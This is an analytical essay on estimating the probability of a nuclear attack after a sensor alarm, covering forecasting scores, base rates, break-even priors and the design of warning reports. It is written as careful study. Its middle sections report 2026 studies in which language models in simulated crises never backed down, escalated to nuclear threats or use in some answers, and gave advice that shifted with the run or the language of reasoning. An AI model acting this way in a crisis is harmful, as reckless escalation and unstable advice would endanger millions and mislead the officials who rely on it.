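An official can now ask a language model how likely an attack is. Researchers test such forecasts on questions whose answers later become known, and usually grade them with the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines the Brier score as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

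*Foresight Arena* (2026) cites 2024 results from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about real events on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. Models have improved much since then, and the best ones may well match superforecasters on questions like these.

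A forecaster can score well with very little insight. If 10% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who answers "10%" every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' scores with base rates.

This problem is much worse for nuclear attack. Suppose the true probability of an attack is one in a million per period. The table gives the expected Brier score of four forecasters, each of whom repeats one forecast every period, and the probability of attack each forecast would imply after an alarm from the detector in the running example.

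| Forecast for every period | Expected Brier score | Probability of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.000001 | 0% |
| One in a million (correct) | 0.000001 | 1% |
| One in a thousand | 0.000002 | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 0.0001 | 99% |

The score barely distinguishes a perfect forecaster from one whose estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Their scores differ by about 1/25,000 of the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench. A forecaster who always gives a probability of zero also gets an excellent score, but would dismiss any alarm, however strong the evidence.

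A logarithmic score penalises false certainty more heavily, and would give the forecast of zero an infinite penalty if an attack happened, but that would be too late to be useful. Until then, testers can learn only from quiet periods, which can show that a prior is much too high but hardly distinguish between low ones. To favour a prior of one in 10 million over one in a million by 100 to 1, testers would need about five million quiet periods, or 580 years if each period is an hour.

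Skill at ordinary forecasting could still help with part of the problem. An analyst might split the chance of nuclear attack into the chance of a crisis, the chance that a crisis becomes a conventional war, and the chance that such a war turns nuclear. Crises and conventional wars are common enough to test a model on, but the last chance would still be a judgement. If the model's estimates were 5% for a crisis this year and 10% for a crisis becoming a war, a judgement between 0.2% and 20% for the last step would put the annual chance of nuclear attack by this route between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

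### How models behave in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 put language models in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in that prediction. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

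No model ever gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. A deadline could greatly change a model's results. In games against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%.

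The prediction step comes closest to estimating an adversary's intent. But the opponent was always a language model, so accurate predictions would show that models can predict each other, but not that they can predict a real government. Every game also began in a crisis, so the design could not show whether a model's predictions account for how rare nuclear attacks are.

Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models in a simulated American-Chinese crisis were more aggressive than national security experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents. A system with that second flaw would be unfit to assess a particular adversary, though today's models may not have it.

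Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked language models for advice instead of having them play a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. Varying the country and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

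In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, whose nuclear recommendations were mostly threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

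Jensen and colleagues supply no correct answers, so these figures measure the models' tendencies, not their accuracy. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a sensible view of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data, and the benchmark results don't show which. A model with this tendency might also overestimate how likely North Korea is to attack, but nobody can infer that from its advice.

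### Do the answers fit together?

A system that can prove difficult theorems can multiply a stated prior by a stated likelihood ratio. The same system is less certain to look for a base rate when nobody supplies one, or to produce estimates of its own that are consistent with Bayes' rule.

Jensen and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. When they ran the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and at least four matched in 67%. Some variation was inevitable because they shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that adds randomness. A model that rates two options about equally will also switch between them. But an officer who asks once cannot tell whether the next run would give a different answer. Averaging many runs would remove the random variation but not any bias.

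Three models made nuclear recommendations more often when given extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. A threat to survival may be a good reason to change the advice, so this increase alone does not show that the models are incoherent. More worryingly, some models in a study by Touchent, which Jensen and colleagues cite, recommended a nuclear strike much less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. The language of the reasoning is no evidence about a crisis, so it should not affect the advice.

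All of this concerns recommendations. Testing a model's estimates of intent would take different questions:

- Do its probabilities for different lengths of time agree? One in a million per hour is about 0.9% per year, so a model that gives both "one in a million this hour" and "10% this year" needs a reason to expect much worse hours ahead.
- If separate sessions ask for the prior, the likelihood ratio and the posterior, does the posterior match the other two?
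- Does an irrelevant detail leave the estimate alone? People often fail this test by dropping the base rate.

Passing would make a model coherent but not necessarily right. The KGB's program presumably added up its 40,000 items consistently.

### When a generated story looks like a forecast

Language models can also write detailed accounts of how a crisis might unfold, including intelligence reports, the adversary's reasoning and a sequence of moves. Planners want such scenarios because they reveal possibilities that people have overlooked.

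A detailed story can mislead because it feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. A story with six steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, has a 1.6% chance of happening as written. Readers who find each step believable may well find the whole story believable too. A story also attributes definite motives to the adversary, and an official who has read it may then see an ambiguous troop movement as the story's second step.

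Counting how many AI-generated scenarios end in war doesn't help estimate an adversary's intent. If a planner asks a model for 100 scenarios of dangerous crises and 60 end in nuclear war, the 60% reflects the request and the kinds of stories the model tends to produce. Similar results from several models would add little evidence, because models' errors tend to be correlated.

Generated scenarios could become more accurate because officials act on them. If a state raises its alert level because a simulation ended badly, its adversary may respond, and the response will look like confirmation. Something similar happened with RYAN, though KGB headquarters needed people abroad to write the alarming reports. No one knows how strongly officials would react to such scenarios in a real crisis.

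### Other ways to set a prior

One alternative is to estimate the probability of attack from a reference class, which is a set of similar cases. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in the 77 years since then no nuclear-armed state has attacked another with them. A frequency of zero would be a poor prior, so statisticians often use Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. This gives 1/79, or about 1.3% per year, which is 1.4 in a million per hour. With this prior, the probability of attack after an alarm would be about 1.4%.

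But an analyst could count crises instead of years. Suppose historians identify 20 serious crises between nuclear-armed states, each lasting two weeks, with no nuclear attack in any of them. The same rule gives a 1/22 (4.5%) chance of attack per crisis, or about 1.4 in 10,000 per hour. At that rate, an alarm would mean a 57% chance of attack. Both calculations use the same history, and choosing between them requires judging whether the present counts as a crisis.

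Another possibility is to ask a panel of experts. In 2010, the American government funded a forecasting tournament in which teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine people's estimates. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes later research that improved the combined prediction by giving more weight to forecasts with features that had been associated with accuracy in the past. Nobody can choose weights this way for nuclear attacks, because no expert has a record of predicting them.

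The method of combining estimates also matters more when the probabilities are tiny. If half the panel says one in a million and half says one in a thousand, the ordinary average again gives 83% after an alarm. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about one in 32,000 and gives 24% after the same alarm. The ordinary average makes sense if one group is right and nobody knows which, but the geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is making a noisy estimate of the same quantity.

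Analysts can give a range of priors instead of a single number. This works well when both ends of the range support the same action, as they do after two independent alarms. After only one alarm, the posterior runs from 1% to 91%, which an official may reasonably consider too wide to be useful.

Whatever method they use, analysts can set the prior before any alarm, perhaps every morning and again after major news, so that the alarm cannot influence a figure meant to exclude it. An AI that estimates intent would need the same protection, so its inputs would have to exclude the live sensor feed and any reports that mention the alarm.

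A fixed prior can go out of date within hours in a crisis. Analysts could prepare several priors in advance for different levels of tension, with written conditions for switching between them. They would also have to record what news each one already reflects.

### Compared with an estimate nobody writes down

Officials who don't state a prior belief about an adversary's intent still have one. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the agencies had little intelligence on the leadership to support this and had explained away facts that did not fit. It concluded that the Soviet leaders' fear had probably been real.

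Historians still disagree about how genuine the Soviet alarm was. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) argues from a large collection of documents that it was partly genuine and partly propaganda. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the episode, continued to believe that the agency could tell Soviet bluster from real preparations for war. Andropov's own view is also unclear. In the month he launched RYAN, he privately told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong.

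If experts who have seen the Soviet leaders' files cannot settle what those leaders believed, nobody can reliably grade an AI's estimates of what leaders believe now. Human estimates have the same problem, but a machine's estimate has some practical advantages. Analysts can rerun the model without a doubtful report and see how much the estimate changes. They can also store every estimate and test the model on thousands of smaller questions, such as whether an exercise will end on schedule. They can do none of this with an unstated human prior, so even a mediocre machine estimate might improve on it by making people say why they disagree.

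A CIA review panel found in 1983 that past intelligence failures had involved breaks with precedent and outcomes that seemed unlikely, and that analysts were too inclined to expect continuity. A model trained on past events may be biased in the same way. Leaders may also give its number too much weight, as the engineers in the Politburo apparently did with the KGB's.

The Board wanted analysts in 1984 to set out each main explanation of Soviet behaviour, give it rough odds such as "two to one", and state the risk of wrongly rejecting it, rather than produce a single number. An AI could draft an assessment like this, and people could dispute each part.

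The Board's example was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on unusual alert. The officers in charge of the exercise sensibly did nothing in response, but they acted on instinct because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean. If analysts had written beforehand that there was a one-in-four chance the Soviets genuinely feared an attack, the officers would have known about that risk.

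## What should the decision-maker be shown?

Suppose the satellite in the running example sounds an alarm at 2.14 a.m. during a crisis. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9,900, and analysts had put the chance of an attack in any given hour at one in a thousand. A combined report on this alarm fits on one line:

> Probability that an attack is under way: 91%.

A separate report needs three sentences:

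> A satellite raised an alarm at 02:14. The alarm is 9,900 times more likely if there is an attack than if there is none. Before the alarm, the chance of an attack in this hour was one in a thousand.

A layered report might look like this:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Summary | One satellite reports missiles, and nothing has confirmed it. Using yesterday's estimate of the adversary, the chance of attack is 91%. To be 99% sure, you would need to have put the chance at 1 in 100 before the alarm. Yesterday's estimate was 1 in 1,000. |
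| Satellite | Alarm at 02:14. |
| Radar | No detection. The radar could not see missiles from that area before 02:29, so its silence means nothing yet. |
| Checks still open | Has test data leaked onto the line? Did anyone announce a rocket launch? |
| Strength of evidence | 9,900 times more probable with an attack than without one. If the radar also alarms, this rises to about 98,000. More sensors on the same computer cannot take it past 100,000, because one fault could trigger them all. |
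| Chance before the alarm | 1 in 1,000 for this hour. The head of strategic warning set this at 18:00 yesterday. It includes the adversary's mobilisation and no later news. |
| The same in counts | In a million hours like this one, expect about 990 alarms from attacks and 100 from faults. |
| Chance now, for a range of priors | 1 in 1,000,000: 1%. 1 in 100,000: 9%. 1 in 10,000: 50%. 1 in 1,000: 91%. 1 in 100: 99%. |

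The combined report works well until something changes. Suppose an engineer reports at 2.20 that yesterday's software update has made the satellite's false alarms ten times as common, which cuts the likelihood ratio to 990. A president with the combined report has to wait for a new figure and cannot check it. With the separate report, someone has to redo the multiplication. With the layered report, the president can find the new chance of attack, about 50%, in the last row, because evidence ten times weaker has the same effect as a prior ten times lower.

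### The break-even prior

The summary in the layered report includes a break-even prior, which is the prior at which the present evidence would just bring the posterior to a chosen threshold. To find it, an adviser runs Bayes' theorem backwards:

break-even prior odds = threshold odds ÷ likelihood ratio

The prior must exceed about 1 in 9,900 for an attack to be more likely than not, which corresponds to threshold odds of 1. A 99% posterior corresponds to threshold odds of 99, so it requires a prior of about 99 / 9,900, or 1 in 100. The table gives the break-even priors for three states of the evidence, using illustrative thresholds of 0.1% for waking officials and 99% for launching.

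| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | To wake officials | For attack to be more likely than not | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm, radar cannot see yet | 9,900 | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Satellite alarm, radar should see missiles but does not | 99 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Both alarm, with a shared fault once in 100,000 hours | 98,000 | 1 in 98 million | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

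None of these figures includes an estimate of how likely the adversary was to attack, so a president who distrusts the machine's estimate of that can still use its sensor results. The president only has to judge whether, before the alarm, an attack in that hour was more or less likely than 1 in 100, which is easier than choosing an exact probability.

The break-even prior also shows which disagreements matter. Suppose one adviser puts the prior at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. Given the satellite alarm, both priors are easily high enough to justify waking officials and far too low for any step that requires 99% certainty, so the advisers agree on both decisions. They still disagree about any step that requires an attack to be more likely than not, which might include moving the president to an airborne command post.

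A display should give the prior both as a chance per hour and as how often attacks would occur at that rate, since few people have any feeling for the chance of war per hour. A frightened president might too readily accept a prior of 1 in 100 per hour, which may sound small but amounts to an attack about every four days. A prior of 1 in 9,900 per hour amounts to slightly less than one attack a year, and 1 in a million per hour to one about every 114 years.

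The president must also judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, while already knowing about the alarm. If the alarm influences that judgement, the president counts the same evidence twice. An estimate recorded the previous evening cannot prevent this error, but the president can compare the judgement with it.

The likelihood ratio still depends on what form the attack is assumed to take. On the illustrative figures used earlier for Petrov's alarm, if the satellite had shown exactly five missiles, the ratio for a massive attack would be about 20. Setting small attacks aside, a president would then need to have believed a massive attack was 83% likely before the alarm to be 99% sure of one after it. An adviser should therefore give a separate break-even prior for each kind of attack that would call for a different response.

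### What experiments on displays have found

No published experiment appears to have given officials the same alarm in combined, separate and layered form. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) came closest. In that experiment, sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automatic detector searched drone photographs for people. The students could also check the photographs, but they had to leave the joystick task to do so.

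One group learned the detector's predictive values, the chances that an alert or a silence is correct. These are posteriors, so this group had a kind of combined report. Another group learned the detector's hit rate (how often it caught real threats) and correct-rejection rate (how often it stayed silent when there was no threat), from which they could have calculated a likelihood ratio. With the less reliable of two detectors, the first group averaged 10.97 points out of 15 per trial and the second averaged 9.93. With the more reliable detector, the averages were 12.22 and 11.38.

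This is limited evidence for combined reports. Du and colleagues did not tell participants the base rate, which was 30%, so the lower-scoring group lacked half of what a separate report would contain. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they followed alerts blindly or how well they detected threats. People shown predictive values scored higher because they were more willing to continue the joystick task without checking for threats when the detector was silent, which is a different problem from deciding how to respond to an alarm, as a president would have to.

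Other researchers have tested likelihood alarms, which replace a single alert with graded ones, such as yellow for "possible" and red for "probable". Each grade corresponds to a rough posterior probability. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant in which 30% of containers were faulty. Using only the alert, the students had to decide whether to repair a container.

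| Alarm system | Alerts (share that were correct) | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | 68 (43%) | 38 |
| Two grades | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Three grades | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. They improved by making fewer unnecessary repairs, while the number of faults they missed did not change significantly. Wiczorek and colleagues treat that as a limitation because missed faults are the greater danger in a plant. Unnecessary action may be the greater danger in a decision to launch nuclear weapons, so the result is more encouraging there.

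The grades may not have caused the improvement. Students with three grades ignored almost all the yellow alerts, as though they had a single alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested such an alarm in *Do we really need more stages?*. It improved people's ability to tell true alerts from false ones, as three grades did, and people missed the fewest real events with it. Student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* also did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one.

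Graded warnings can even do harm. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a plain "danger" or "safe" message with a four-grade version in a baggage-screening experiment. When the AI was right 90% of the time, people with the graded messages were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than both people with the plain messages and the AI on its own. Only six people worked with the 90% system, so the result could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that more detail about uncertainty always helps.

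*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) concerns people who sort computer-security alerts. Misaligned confidence signals led to worse results than the baseline display, while signals aligned with the decision improved results. The paper attributes the harm mainly to overconfidence and the misuse of thresholds. Showing only "91%" could plausibly cause the same problem in a warning centre, because the decision-maker can't see which actions 91% is enough to justify.

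The layered specimen includes counts because research on natural frequencies suggests that counts help at least somewhat. Du and colleagues used percentages and left a comparison with counts to later work. Researchers could test the three kinds of report without much difficulty by giving warning officers the same simulated alarms in different formats, adding a piece of news halfway through, and comparing the officers' estimates with the calculated answer.

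### The Navy's display after the *Vincennes*

The most realistic trial of a display with some features of a layered report came from a research programme that the US Navy set up in response to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. Researchers in the programme, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), first watched experienced crews in simulated crises. The crews mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment regardless of new information. The crew of the *Vincennes*, which shot down the airliner, had made similar mistakes.

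*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display meant to prevent such errors. It showed an aircraft's past flight path and an arrow indicating whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another part, called the basis for assessment, listed the evidence for and against the current view of the aircraft, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer had to accept. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to judge it a threat, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

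Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early on, and were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They also spent less time asking each other for basic sensor data. The teams issued about as many warnings to approaching aircraft either way, so the display does not seem to have made them more aggressive in general.

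Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested all the parts of the system together, so it is unknown how much the list of evidence contributed. Commanders and their deputies used the displays of flight path, track data and planned responses most. They rated the list as substantially helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998), a later account of the trial, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues wrote that significant work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them.

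*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) reports that air-defence officers typically relied on 6 to 13 cues to judge an aircraft. The most important were its origin, its identity signal, intelligence reports and its altitude, so officers were already combining sensor readings with intelligence about the adversary. When a reading did not fit their view of the aircraft, they explained it away about 36% of the time, and there was no sign that they switched to a different view.

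Liebhaber and Feher built an algorithm whose threat ratings correlated fairly well (0.71) with those of experienced officers. The correlation shows that the algorithm imitated the officers, but not that its ratings or theirs were correct. An AI adviser trained to match expert ratings would likewise learn to blend sensor evidence and intent, and would copy any mistakes the experts make when they blend them.

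Officers also said they distrusted numerical threat ratings, which looked more precise than such a subjective judgement could be. They preferred a graphic marked high, medium or low. Their complaint is fair, but words alone would repeat the problem with NORAD's "high confidence", which could cover both a 9% and a 99% chance of attack. A reasonable compromise would be a scale from one in a million to one in two, with marks for the official prior and the break-even priors. An official could quickly see which break-even marks the prior had passed, and the spacing would show how rough the estimate was.

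### Rules for producing the numbers

Warning centres also need rules about who sets each number and when, because a good layout doesn't help if the alarm has biased the numbers in it. They should fix the prior before the alarm and record the date and the name of the person responsible. They should report any later news as a separate item with its own likelihood ratio. If analysts revise the prior instead, nobody can tell whether the alarm influenced them.

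The person or model that judges the sensor evidence should not see the prior, because it could bias the judgment. Forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking for the same reason. But the assessor needs to know about possible innocent explanations, such as announced launches. According to Hayes, the American warning instruction already sorts domestic and cooperative launches by how likely the sensors are to detect them, and puts research rockets in their own category.

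Each number should also come with a record of what went into it, so that nobody raises an estimate because of a mobilisation that the prior already includes. The American system guards against this kind of double counting in its messages. Hayes explains that warning data travels by both a fast and a slow route in case one fails, and software deletes the second copy so that nobody processes it as a new event. Releasing one missile under two track numbers counts as an error.

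Caution should affect only the threshold for action. Under the American instruction, the warning centre relays a worst case for missiles aimed at forces overseas, while identifying any information known to be false. This makes sense for troops who need to take shelter. But a worst-case reading already allows for the harm of missing an attack, so a president who also sets a low threshold for that reason counts the harm twice. Paté-Cornell describes a similar difficulty in an American exercise that simulated a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Seattle. Regulators had built their models to err on the safe side, which made them too pessimistic to predict where the plume would go.

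Finally, launching should require a minimum of sensor evidence that no amount of tension can lower. Suppose a state requires a likelihood ratio of at least 90,000, from at least two types of sensor. Two alarms meet this requirement even with the shared fault, because their ratio is about 98,000. A satellite alarm alone does not, even if intelligence had put the prior probability of attack at 50% and Bayes' theorem then gives 99.99%. NORAD's two-of-three rule, by contrast, let tension substitute for a missing sensor. Meeting the minimum would not be enough to justify a launch, because in calm times the probability of attack after the same two alarms is only 9%.

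This rule deliberately overrides Bayes' theorem because the prior is the number most likely to be badly wrong in a crisis. If everyone could trust the prior, the rule would be a mistake. An attacker could also exploit the rule by blinding the radars to stop the defender from reaching the minimum. Satellites that detect nuclear explosions reduce this problem because they would provide a different kind of sensor evidence once weapons began to land. But a state that expects to lose most of its missiles before then would find the rule much harder to accept than a state with submarines at sea.

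### Minutes to read it

A president woken in the night probably will not read eight rows of a table, so in a layered report the summary is for the president and the other rows are for the staff, who can check them while the president is coming to the telephone. In the TADMUS trial, officers rated the quick-look parts of the display easier to use than the parts that were mostly text. Voice reports already follow a script. According to Hayes, the first message about missiles aimed at forces overseas gives the number of launches (one or several), the nearest country and, where required, the areas at risk. Adding "one type of sensor, radar cannot confirm yet" would lengthen the message by about three seconds.

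A harder objection is that leaders may not have time for any report. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues write in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that the American policy of launching under attack required land-based missiles to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning, and that the launch sequence takes at least five. That leaves at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment, reaching the president and the decision. A computer can fill in the layered report almost instantly, so it adds only the time needed to read it. But if a submarine fires from close by and leaders have about three minutes, a better layout will not help much.

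To give the president more time, Falcone and colleagues favour a policy called "decide under attack", in which the president can order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. An order that can be cancelled does less harm in a false alarm, so it needs a lower probability of attack to be justified and has a lower break-even prior. But the order stands if communications fail, so a false alarm followed by a communications failure could start a war. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy might try to cause both, but expect that other channels would still work if there had been no real attack.

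Leaders might also read only half of the report. If they see only the 91%, they are in the same position as with a combined report. If they see only "9,900 times more probable", they may take it for near-proof of an attack, which is worse. The summary therefore leaves out the likelihood ratio and puts the break-even prior next to the official prior. Each of these figures means little without the other, so it is harder to use just one.

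Showing a range of posteriors carries different risks. A leader who sees a range from 1% to 99% may conclude that the adviser knows nothing, or pick whichever figure supports a decision already made. Marking the official prior on the range should help with the first problem. For the second, a written record at least lets others see when a leader has departed from the official prior.

General Cotton, the former head of US Strategic Command, hoped that AI would give commanders what Saltini and colleagues describe as a comprehensive and unified operational picture. A layered report is compatible with this goal as long as staff can still examine its parts. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional warning sergeant who can no longer check alarms against the raw data because new machine-learning software has made it inaccessible. He therefore has no grounds for believing or doubting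 the warning on his screen.

### When there is time for another test

Biological attacks leave more time for warning because people exposed to a germ usually take days to fall ill. BioWatch, an American programme that began in 2003, placed air samplers in major cities. Originally, technicians collected the samplers' filters about once a day and took them to a laboratory to be tested for the DNA of dangerous organisms. A result typically came within a day and a half of a release. That would be too slow for missile warning, but it could still leave time to give people antibiotics before they developed anthrax.

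A positive test on an air filter is good evidence that an organism's DNA was in the air but much weaker evidence of an attack, because some of the organisms tested for also live in soil and wild animals. In October 2003, air samplers in Houston picked up traces of the bacterium that causes tularaemia. Health officials looked for patients, found none, and treated the traces as natural.

Suppose natural traces set off a city's samplers on one day in a thousand, the samplers catch 90% of attacks, and the prior probability of an attack is one in a million per day. A positive filter then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which raises the probability of an attack to about 0.09%. Suppose officials then make further independent checks, and each gives a result ten times more probable after an attack than after a natural release.

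| Evidence | Chance of attack | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive filter | 0.09% | Collect more samples, alert hospitals |
| One further check | 0.9% | Prepare antibiotics |
| Two further checks | 8% | Start giving antibiotics to those most exposed |
| Three further checks | 47% | Treat everyone who may have been exposed |

The checks have to distinguish an attack from a natural source. Running the DNA test again would only confirm that the organism was there. It would be more useful to check whether the positive samplers lie in a line downwind of one point, or whether the strain occurs locally. Officials would also have to stop testing at some point, because antibiotics work much better before people fall ill.

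A combined report does less harm here than in missile warning, because officials have time to ask how the adviser reached the figure and to correct it if the prior was wrong. They can also start with modest precautions and increase them as results come in. A layered report would still help them choose the next test, because it would show which innocent explanations the evidence had not ruled out.
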